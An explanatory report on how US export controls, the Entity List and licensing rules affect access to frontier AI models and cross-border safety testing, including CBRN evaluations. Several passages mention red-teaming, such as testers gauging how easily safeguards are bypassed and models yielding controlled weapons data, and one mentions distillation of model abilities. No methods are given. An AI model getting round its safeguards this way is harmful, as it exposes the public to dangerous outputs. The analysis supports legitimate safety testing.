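The administration had reversed that request by 11 October, so American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While it lasted, the request affected British testers much as a licence requirement would have, but it was harder to contest because the administration cited no regulation and there was no licence to apply for.

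In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from the June order that a producing country can withdraw access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". Such withdrawals are a particular problem for safety testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated, and observes that developers and governments have not agreed on how much is enough.

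### Is using a model an export?

The department acted through an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

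Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied this provision to every foreign person in the world. The department might argue that a user in Britain could pass access on to someone in China, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

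The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter on 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Kessler later said that no interagency review was necessary. That matches what he has said about is-informed letters in general, but it does not clearly answer the question about section 4817.

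Both provisions also require an export, and using a model may not involve one. The government could be controlling the weights, the model's individual replies, or any use of the running model.

A control on access to the weights fits the law best. An engineer who can open the weight files has the information needed to run a copy of the model elsewhere. Showing those files to a foreign colleague looks like a release of technology, although there is some doubt because weights resemble object code. A control limited to the weights would affect only a few of Anthropic's employees. Ordinary users would notice no change, because the weights stay on the company's servers when they use the model.

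Suppose a Canadian programmer living in New York on a work visa asks Fable 5 to repair a piece of software. They receive the repaired code but never see the model's weights, source code or internal design. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release, because neither reveals the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange of prompt and reply as a release of the model.

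BIS has long held that remote use of software is not in itself an export, which supports the same conclusion. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's 2009, 2011 and 2014 advisory opinions on cloud services were still on its website at the end of June 2026, and companies widely relied on them. The June letter did not reconcile its approach with those opinions.

The department's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model can acquire many of the original's abilities even if its developer never sees the original's weights. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way, so the company could not easily dismiss the risk in court.

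Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can partly do this with much effort, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not create a release either. The comparison is persuasive for the programmer in New York but helps a user in Toronto less, because sending object code abroad is still an export. A user abroad therefore has to rely mainly on the cloud opinions. Distillation also requires a massive number of prompts, so it is a poor reason to stop a safety tester who sends a few thousand.

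Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory that a reply could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the argument about what counts as a release, because the developer clearly releases each reply to the user. But it supports controls on particular replies, whereas Lutnick named whole models in his letter and did not say which controlled items their replies would help anyone develop. Rozenshtein concludes that a complete ban on foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous replies, which was the point in dispute.

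### The lawsuit and the law since June

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models and their replies were "informational materials", which the sanctions statute, IEEPA, protects from some government controls.

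Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided these questions. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

Officials have kept the option open. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if developers did not follow the process in President Trump's 2 June executive order. Under that order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early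 use.

Developers have reason to follow the voluntary process. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. A foreign safety group could therefore lose early access because it was not on an approved list, even if export law allowed the developer to include it.

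The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote use of items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress on 30 June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. A bill that only one chamber has passed is limited evidence of what an older law means, but their reading matches BIS's own opinions.

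Is-informed letters are private, so another developer could receive one without outside researchers knowing until their access stopped.

### How laboratories can manage foreign staff

The order alarmed AI companies partly because they depend heavily on researchers from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions.

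These figures overstate how many people a rule on foreign persons would affect, since they include citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad. They do show how much American AI research could lose if such people left. The day after the June order, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus had predicted it would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Fortune also quoted a commentator's guess that some people worried about catastrophic risks from AI might welcome the order because it could slow development.

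Other industries have managed foreign employees' access to controlled technology for decades. Defence contractors, chipmakers and research universities use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

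Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt these plans and extend them to record what employees ask internal models and how the models respond. A conventional plan records who opened which files, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

The article also recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm an employee's access could cause.

| Employee's access | Recommended vetting |
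|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Check of immigration status and of government restricted-party lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of cyber or weapons-related abilities | Review of travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern |
| Ability to move raw weights or switch off safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for the most sensitive roles |

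Safety researchers would often fall into the second or third group because they test unreleased models and sometimes remove safeguards to see what a model can do. They could face closer scrutiny than colleagues who build ordinary products.

Vetting has its own legal limits. In California, where most leading laboratories are headquartered, an employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy. Companies may be reluctant to hand over a report about possible ties to a foreign intelligence service. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting. Under such a partnership, the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the laboratory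 only a recommendation.

Some employees will still need a deemed-export licence, for example because their job involves controlled chip designs or because BIS has sent the laboratory an is-informed letter. Work on models alone rarely requires one, because most unpublished weights seem to fall into EAR99. Each application covers one person and includes their CV, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. BIS can make approval conditional on the safeguards in a technology control plan. The employee must not have access to the controlled work until BIS decides.

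Whether a laboratory must apply for a licence can depend on a researcher's nationality. Licence exceptions let laboratories release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without applying. No comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals, the largest group of leading AI researchers trained abroad. A new colleague from a partner country might therefore start work on a restricted project at once, while one from China would have to wait for a licence.

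The ITAR are stricter still, because the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory cannot always predict whether a model's reply will contain military technical data, so Just Security expects that some laboratories will have to bar Chinese employees from certain weapons-related tests but let them use the model for other work.

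## Do the rules hinder tests for weapons-related dangers?

Export law can complicate these tests even when every participant comes from the United States or a close ally. The obstacles are greatest when a foreign colleague would see confidential information about military agents, or about two toxins that need a licence for every destination. A Canadian or British tester can see most other biological information without a licence. The public evidence is mainly legal analysis and company statements, so it is less clear how much testing the rules have prevented.

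A CBRN evaluation tests whether a model could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These tests have become more important as models have improved. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often surpassed human experts in biology.

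### What testers see

Evaluators ask a model short questions to check what it knows, hold long conversations with it, and give it tasks with many steps. Some tests use harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Evaluators also record how easily a user could get around the model's safeguards.

Developers rarely do all of this testing alone. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and the UK AI Security Institute (under its earlier name) among the outside bodies that developers bring in. Many leading biosecurity specialists are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries, and some of them work in the United States.

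The test questions, the model's answers and the final report can all contain controlled information. Suppose a British biologist works in the San Francisco office of an American developer, and an American colleague shows them a transcript in which the model gives unpublished details of how to produce a pathogen on the Commerce Control List. Under the deemed-export rule, the colleague has exported technology to the United Kingdom. The same would be true if the details were in a test question the colleague had written. The problem can continue after the test ends, because engineers who repair a weakness it exposed may need to see the details too.

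A developer can more easily tell a foreign colleague how often a model gave dangerous answers than show them the answers, because scores alone raise fewer problems.

Sharing test material between companies raises the same issue. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, proposed that AI laboratories share sets of requests that models should refuse, including some about CBRN weapons, to compare their safeguards using a common benchmark. The proposal covered only material that is legal to share and mentioned the ITAR as a relevant control.

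### When a model's answer is controlled information

The EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. British law seems similar. 3PB, a barristers' chambers, reads it as covering an AI model only if the model matches a listed specification or conveys information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

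Much of what a model writes repeats public sources, and public information is generally outside both the EAR and the ITAR. But this exclusion does not cover every answer. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. The ITAR exclusion is also narrower than the EAR one, so information on an open website might qualify under the EAR but not the ITAR. A reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question, and neither is a confidential test report.

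The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether models produce controlled information. It worked with a specialist who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items, without using jailbreaks or other tricks. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

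This is good evidence that the legal problem is real, but it does not show how common it is. The result rests on expert judgement rather than a government ruling, and the test items were not designed to check whether the information was accurate. The institute tested only for ITAR data, and it has not disclosed the categories because doing so could help readers evade the controls. The tests therefore do not establish that the models gave controlled answers about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But CBRN evaluators push models much harder than the institute did, often without the models' final safeguards in place, so they could well obtain more controlled data.

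Rozenshtein applied similar reasoning to the Anthropic order, and the Harvard Law Review responded that potential access to such replies is not a release. If both are right, giving a British tester access to a model is not itself an export, but an export may occur during the test, when the model gives a particular answer. The developer cannot know beforehand whether that will happen.

### Sharing biological information with allies under the EAR

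Whether an export needs a licence depends on the information and the country receiving it. For biological tests, the most useful route is the way the rules treat exports to members of the Australia Group. The group's 43 members, including the United States and most of its Western allies, coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items.

Until December 2023, US exporters needed a licence to send listed pathogens and toxins, or the technology for producing them, even to members of the Australia Group. BIS approved about 1,000 such applications in 2021 and denied none, according to its *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023). It concluded that these exports carried little risk and removed most of the requirement. A developer can now show a Canadian or British employee most unpublished information of this kind without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted.

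The April 2026 version of BIS's *Control Policy* still requires a licence for technology to produce two toxins, whatever the destination, expressly including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A Federal Register (2024) notice identifies the toxins as ricin and saxitoxin. BIS kept them under the stricter rule because of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons.

How serious the problem is depends partly on which toxin or pathogen the test concerns. One of the main examples that Bloomfield and colleagues give is a Canadian researcher who writes prompts about ricin. That researcher might need a licence. If the prompts concerned most other listed toxins or pathogens, sharing the information would still be an export to Canada, but it would not need a licence under the EAR.

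The table summarises how the rules apply to biological information.

| Information shown to a colleague | Canadian or British colleague | Colleague from outside the Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Information that meets the publication rules | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished methods of producing most listed pathogens and toxins | No licence | BIS licence in most cases |
| Unpublished methods of producing ricin or saxitoxin | BIS licence | BIS licence |
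| Technical data on agents designed or modified for military use | State Department approval | State Department approval, which it normally refuses for Chinese nationals |

China is not a member of the Australia Group. BIS decides license applications case by case and refuses them if the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. It considers the export's purpose, the reliability of the people involved and the risk of diversion, and for China it also applies a separate national-security policy. A joint safety test with a Chinese university has a peaceful purpose, but the application would have to cover information that might help someone make a weapon, so BIS seems unlikely to approve anything detailed.

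The rules for chemical and nuclear tests are similar. BIS does not require a licence to send Australia Group countries most technology for producing listed chemical precursors. It also exempts many nuclear items from licensing when they go to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a comparable body for nuclear trade. But the Energy Department has its own rules on assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, so a full CBRN evaluation could involve three agencies.

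When the Australia Group treatment is not enough, a developer may be able to use Licence Exception GOV. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* covers exports to agencies of cooperating governments, among others. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the exception lets a developer send controlled technology to a foreign ministry, agency or international organisation working with the US or an allied government on biodefence or stopping the spread of weapons. The recipient must use the technology for official rather than commercial purposes. The UK AI Security Institute might fit that description because it is part of the British government, but a private British testing firm would not.

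Otherwise, the developer must apply for a licence. BIS can grant one that lasts several years and covers repeated transfers to named people, so a company with a stable team need not apply again for each new model. This suits AI testing less well than ordinary engineering, because the developer has to describe the technology it will share, and part of the purpose of the test is to find out what the model can produce. A specialist who joins at short notice would also need a new approval.

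### The ITAR and military agents

The ITAR cover biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and related technical data. The EAR usually cover questions about growing an ordinary pathogen, but the ITAR may cover questions about turning it into a weapon. The evaluations that matter most for public safety are therefore the most likely to fall under the stricter rules. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise a pathogen might need government approval.

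The State Department must approve nearly every export of such data, including to allies. Since 2024, an ITAR exemption, set out in eCFR's *§ 126.7 Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, has let approved parties in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom exchange many military items without a licence. Canada has an older exemption of its own. But the 2024 exemption leaves out a long list of items, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Excluded Technology List*, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that neither exemption covers controlled information about biological agents.

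The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) notice that created the exemption also set up faster licensing for certain exports to Australia, Britain and Canada, which could shorten the wait for some testers. Like BIS, the department can also approve repeated transfers to named people over several years.

A developer can avoid these problems by letting only US persons see the sensitive material. That would exclude a British specialist on a work visa, but not one with a green card. A technology control plan can limit the restriction to the relevant transcripts, so that excluded colleagues can still work on the rest of the evaluation.

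### The separate rule on US persons

One part of the EAR could affect even an American who tests a model alone in the United States and shares nothing. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids US persons to support the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a BIS licence. "Support" includes any service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. No licence exceptions are available.

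The earlier rule was narrower and covered only work that a person knows "will directly assist" in making these weapons, according to an unofficial copy on LegalFix. BIS rewrote the section in 2021 under the Export Control Reform Act, which directs the President to control Americans' activities connected with such weapons.

An evaluator who gets a model to describe steps towards a biological weapon has arguably produced something that may assist a weapon-maker. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not count as support, because testing a model differs fundamentally from developing a weapon. The wording of the rule favours their view, because the service has to assist or benefit an actual weapons activity and the person has to know that it may. An evaluator who keeps the transcript secure and uses it to improve safeguards is not knowingly helping any weapons effort.

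The doubt comes from the word "may" and the lack of a stated exception for safety work. Section 744.6 expressly exempts published information and fundamental research from its limits on helping foreign chipmakers, but does not expressly exempt them from its weapons rule. BIS has not issued guidance on AI evaluations, and a researcher facing possible prison time might not want to rely on a sensible reading of the text. The section does not apply where another department already requires a licence for the same activity, so an evaluator with State Department approval should not also need a BIS licence.

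Prosecution of a good-faith tester seems unlikely, since criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. The more realistic risk is that a cautious laboratory or university will tell its staff to ask milder questions.

### Licensing times and testing schedules

Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first authorisation can take "a month or more", while competition pushes developers to finish evaluations within weeks. Suppose a developer gives outside testers three weeks with a new model, but approval for a South African specialist takes five. Unless the developer applied well before the model was ready, it must delay the release, go ahead without the specialist, or break the law. One evaluation might also need several approvals, from more than one agency and for different people.

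The paperwork accounts for little of the delay. BIS estimated in 2023 that a typical submission took 29.4 minutes to complete. Working out whether the information is controlled can take an expert hours, according to Just Security, and then the developer has to wait.

The "month or more" figure is the source's own estimate rather than an official statistic for AI evaluations, and it describes a first application. A developer that obtained a multiyear authorisation in January would not face the same wait in June if the new test involved the same people and kinds of technology. The conflict with release schedules is therefore likely to be worst for small testing groups, new staff and unfamiliar subjects.

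OpenAI has publicly said the problem affects its work. In a letter to the White House that dealt mostly with energy supply, the company's chief global affairs officer complained of a "lengthy license approval process" and asked for general permission to do CBRN safety work with vetted staff (Lehane, 2025). The letter gives no example of a test that OpenAI postponed or narrowed. Bloomfield and colleagues, who propose special exceptions for such testing, treat the letter as a sign of real difficulty but do not describe a specific case either.

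Both sources deserve some weight. OpenAI knows its own operations, and Khawam worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer. But OpenAI was asking for lighter regulation on many subjects, and much of the published legal analysis comes from people at one institute.

Two examples show that the rules have not stopped allied testing altogether. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves cite a paper in *Science* in which specialists at American, British and Swiss institutions found ways that AI could defeat the screening of DNA orders, and helped to fix the weaknesses. It is unclear from either example whether the participants obtained licences or left out material that would have needed one.

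### Liability as a reason to test

Export law may also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, that is arguably an export. Just Security argues that if the model is closed, the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed and deployed it, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company could be fined even if the user tricked the model.

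A developer that fears such a fine has good reason to find out what its model will output before the public does. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, and want the agencies to make testing easier without removing this incentive.

The incentive to test is weaker than it could be. Just Security notes that neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, so a company cannot easily judge its risk. Testing also creates a record. If a company learns that its model gives out export-controlled information and releases it anyway, it will find it harder to argue later that the violation was an honest mistake. A badly advised company might therefore prefer not to test.

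Liability also gives a developer no particular reason to include foreign specialists. The developer can avoid the deemed-export problem by using a team of only US persons to look for controlled answers. Whether that team finds as much as one with foreign specialists depends on how much of the missing expertise Americans have, and in biosecurity, citizens of allied countries have much of it.

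## What may be shared with an institution on the Entity List?

A US researcher may talk with colleagues at a listed organisation, write papers with them and send them anything already public. Sending them unpublished code, model weights or technical reports usually requires a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. This restriction matters to AI safety because the list has included the developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence since early 2025. Both have taken part in international safety efforts.

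### How BIS adds and removes organisations

The interagency committee that controls the list can add a foreign organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organisation need not have broken export law. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the conduct need not involve American items.

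The committee adds an organisation to the list by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2025), so a single department can block a removal. BIS can act without inviting public comment. The Beijing Academy's listing took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before the Federal Register published the notice.

A listed organisation that wants to be removed must apply in English and supply supporting documents. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that preparing such a request takes 15 hours. BIS first reviews the request internally, with no stated time limit, and the committee then has 30 days to review it. The restrictions stay in place throughout. Miller & Chevalier's figures add up to 143 additions between March and October 2025, followed by one removal in November.

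The committee sometimes removes organisations from the list to support scientific cooperation. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, it removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, partly to make joint research easier. That decision followed several years of closer ties between the United States and India, so Chinese laboratories have little reason to expect the same.

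### What the licence requirement covers

Each entry on the list states which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. The entries for Zhipu and the Beijing Academy cover "all items subject to the EAR" and set a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives good reason not to. This is the most common policy. Some organisations face a stricter "policy of denial", while others need a licence only for certain items on the control list.

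"All items" includes EAR99 items, so an American researcher needs a licence to send unpublished EAR99 code to the Beijing Academy, even if the researcher could send it to an unlisted Chinese university without one. A British colleague who forwards the American code to the Academy also needs a licence.

Published information and fundamental research remain outside the EAR, whoever receives them. According to BIS, software and technology from a joint project with a listed university do not need a licence if the collaboration "remains limited to fundamental research". But BIS treats any transaction with a listed organisation as a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks.

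Suppose an American researcher and a colleague at the Beijing Academy develop a test of whether models deceive their users. They may exchange drafts, data and code that they intend to publish. But evaluators often keep part of a test private so that developers cannot train models to pass it. If the private part is a working program, the American probably needs a licence to send it. A list of questions might not count as technology or software, although BIS has not said so.

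Warnings about dangerous flaws are harder to share. Suppose an American tester finds a way around a Zhipu model's safeguards and wants to tell the company privately. The fundamental research exclusion probably applies if the tester plans to publish the method after Zhipu fixes the flaw. If the tester has no such plan, a detailed explanation may need a licence, though the tester could probably still tell Zhipu that the flaw exists and how often the attack worked.

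The table applies these rules to an organisation whose entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

| What the US researcher does | Is a licence needed because of the listing? |
|---|---|
| Discusses published work or general ideas | No |
| Sends published papers, code or weights | No |
| Exchanges drafts and data for a paper that both sides intend to publish | No, unless they include controlled material from elsewhere |
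| Sends private evaluation code or unpublished weights | Yes |
| Sends a table of test scores | Probably not |
| Sends a confidential report on how to retrain a model | Probably |
| Downloads the organisation's open models | No |
| Shows private source code to its employee visiting the United States | Possibly, as a deemed export |
| Gives that visitor a laptop | Not for the handover, but yes before the visitor takes it abroad |

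BIS does not regulate imports, so an American may also receive unpublished results from a listed organisation. But a researcher who receives a private program from Zhipu and corrects it may need a licence to send it back.

### Employees, students and neighbours

An employee of a listed university is subject to the same licence requirements as the university, even if an American company also employs them. These requirements do not extend to students, because students do not owe the university the duties that its staff and officers do. An American company may therefore take on a doctoral student from a listed university as an intern and show them private code, subject to the ordinary deemed-export rules, but may need a licence to show the same code to the student's supervisor. BIS treats both the student's enrolment and a job applicant's past employment at a listed organisation as red flags.

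A university's listing covers its departments and laboratories, but not a legally separate company unless BIS lists that company as well. Sharing an address with a listed organisation is a red flag, so the exporter must confirm that the two organisations are different. Zhipu has a listed address in Building 9 at No. 1 Zhongguancun East Road in Beijing, and the Beijing Academy has one in Building 8. A safety start-up that rented an office in either building could expect extra questions from American partners.

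American institutions may refuse contact that the law permits. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* describes a "general practice of declining" visits, guest lectures, staff exchanges, research sponsorship and other activities with listed organisations. The laboratory's export control office first checks whether an activity needs a licence. Even if it doesn't, the activity can go ahead only if the division's leaders approve an exception, after considering matters such as military ties, funding and the visitor's background. The guidance also suggests considering the risk of not engaging.

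This caution has some basis in experience. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that nine university disclosures concerned possible breaches of the deemed-export rules, most often in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and aerospace. Those cases are poor comparisons for a co-written alignment paper, which may involve no controlled technology.

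### Which listed organisations matter to AI safety?

Zhipu, which develops the GLM family of AI models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set limits on severe risks from their most advanced models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within those limits.

Eight months later, on 16 January 2025, BIS listed Zhipu and nine related companies. In the Federal Register notice, BIS said that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice does not name a military customer, weapon or project, or mention the company's safety commitments, so an outside researcher cannot tell from it which parts of Zhipu's work caused the concern. The restrictions cover all of the company's work, including its safety research.

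The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, helped to host a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the Academy of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". BIS also extended the Academy's licence requirement to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, which probably matters more to chip suppliers than to researchers sharing evaluation code.

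The Academy asked the United States to reverse the decision. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that the Academy said its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken part in international safety dialogues. The Academy had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets.

That reply, as reported, does not address the allegation about defence work. An institute can publish its models and join safety dialogues while also working for the armed forces, and the test for listing does not involve weighing one against the other. But the Academy's openness limits the effect of the listing, because Americans can study its published models and discuss them with its staff without a licence.

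The United States added Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen that trains large AI models, to the Entity List in January 2025. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives one explanation for a group of organisations that includes the laboratory, citing support for China's military modernisation and ties to activities such as hypersonic weapons development. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the concern was about the laboratory's AI work.

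The main listed universities have close links to defence research. They include the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs, Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. An exporter also has to watch for listed universities using other names. BIS alleged that the American software company Cadence had "reason to know" that a customer called Central South CAD Center was really the National University of Defense Technology. Cadence admitted 61 violations of the EAR and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. Miller & Chevalier put the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million.

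BIS neither added nor removed any organisation in the first half of 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the interagency panel had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If it does add DeepSeek, Americans could still use the company's published models but would need a licence to send it private code.

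Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS listed the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. BIS did not state in the rule that they had done so. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba also develops AI models, but a listing does not by itself extend to a parent company.

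### Companies half owned by listed organisations

For many years, BIS applied Entity List restrictions only to the organisations it named, which is why the Zhipu notice listed ten companies separately. BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 per cent rule. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the rule covered any foreign company in which listed organisations together owned at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. It also counted shares held by organisations on BIS's separate list of military users and by some sanctioned parties.

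Suppose Zhipu owned 30% of a new company that tests AI models, and a listed university owned another 20%. Under the Affiliates Rule, an American would need a licence to send the company private code, even though the company itself was not on any list. If the university owned only 15%, the rule would not apply.

The rule would make partners harder to check, because searching the government's combined list of restricted parties would no longer be enough. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS advises screening for ownership separately. A large exporter can buy ownership data and employ people to interpret it, but a small safety group might struggle to find out who owns a private Chinese company and might prefer to avoid the partnership.

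BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. The suspension was part of a trade deal that followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics and many other products, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

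The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. The rule will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again. On the day the extension took effect, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links the Chinese decision to the latest round of trade talks. The Affiliates Rule's future seems to depend more on those talks than on any judgement about research.

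During the suspension, an American may send EAR99 code to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed organisation without a licence. BIS still encourages the sender to confirm that the subsidiary is legally separate and will not pass the code on. If the subsidiary is a front for its parent, it is likely breaking the law, and a sender who knows this may be too.

### Technical standards

Engineers from rival companies often write technical standards together, which may require them to explain unpublished work. This became a legal problem in May 2019, when BIS listed Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that was active in many standards bodies. An American engineer who described an unpublished design at a standards meeting might have been exporting technology to Huawei. BIS recounts in *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* that it issued a temporary licence within days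 for certain dealings with the company.

Some American companies were still uncertain about the rules and held back from standards work that Huawei could continue without them. US officials feared that these companies would lose influence over standards used by the whole industry. BIS first made an allowance for standards work with Huawei. In September 2022 it extended the allowance to every organisation on the Entity List, and let companies release software as well as technology without a licence. The allowance covered EAR99 and other less sensitive material, along with some encryption.

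In July 2024 BIS placed such releases outside the EAR altogether, as long as the standard is public or meant to become public. An American evaluator can now explain an unpublished EAR99 test procedure to a Zhipu engineer while they draft an international standard for testing AI models. If they later adapt the procedure for a private project, the standards rule no longer covers the exchange, and the American may need a licence to send the new version.

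## What do sanctions mean for publishing and conferences?

US sanctions seldom stop anyone from reading or publishing a foreign researcher's finished paper. They are more likely to interfere with related activities, such as heavy editing, joint programming, paying conference fees and inviting speakers. In March 2026 the NeurIPS conference organisers announced a submission ban that went well beyond what sanctions law required. They corrected it within four days, after two Chinese scientific bodies had turned against the conference.

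### Dealings and services

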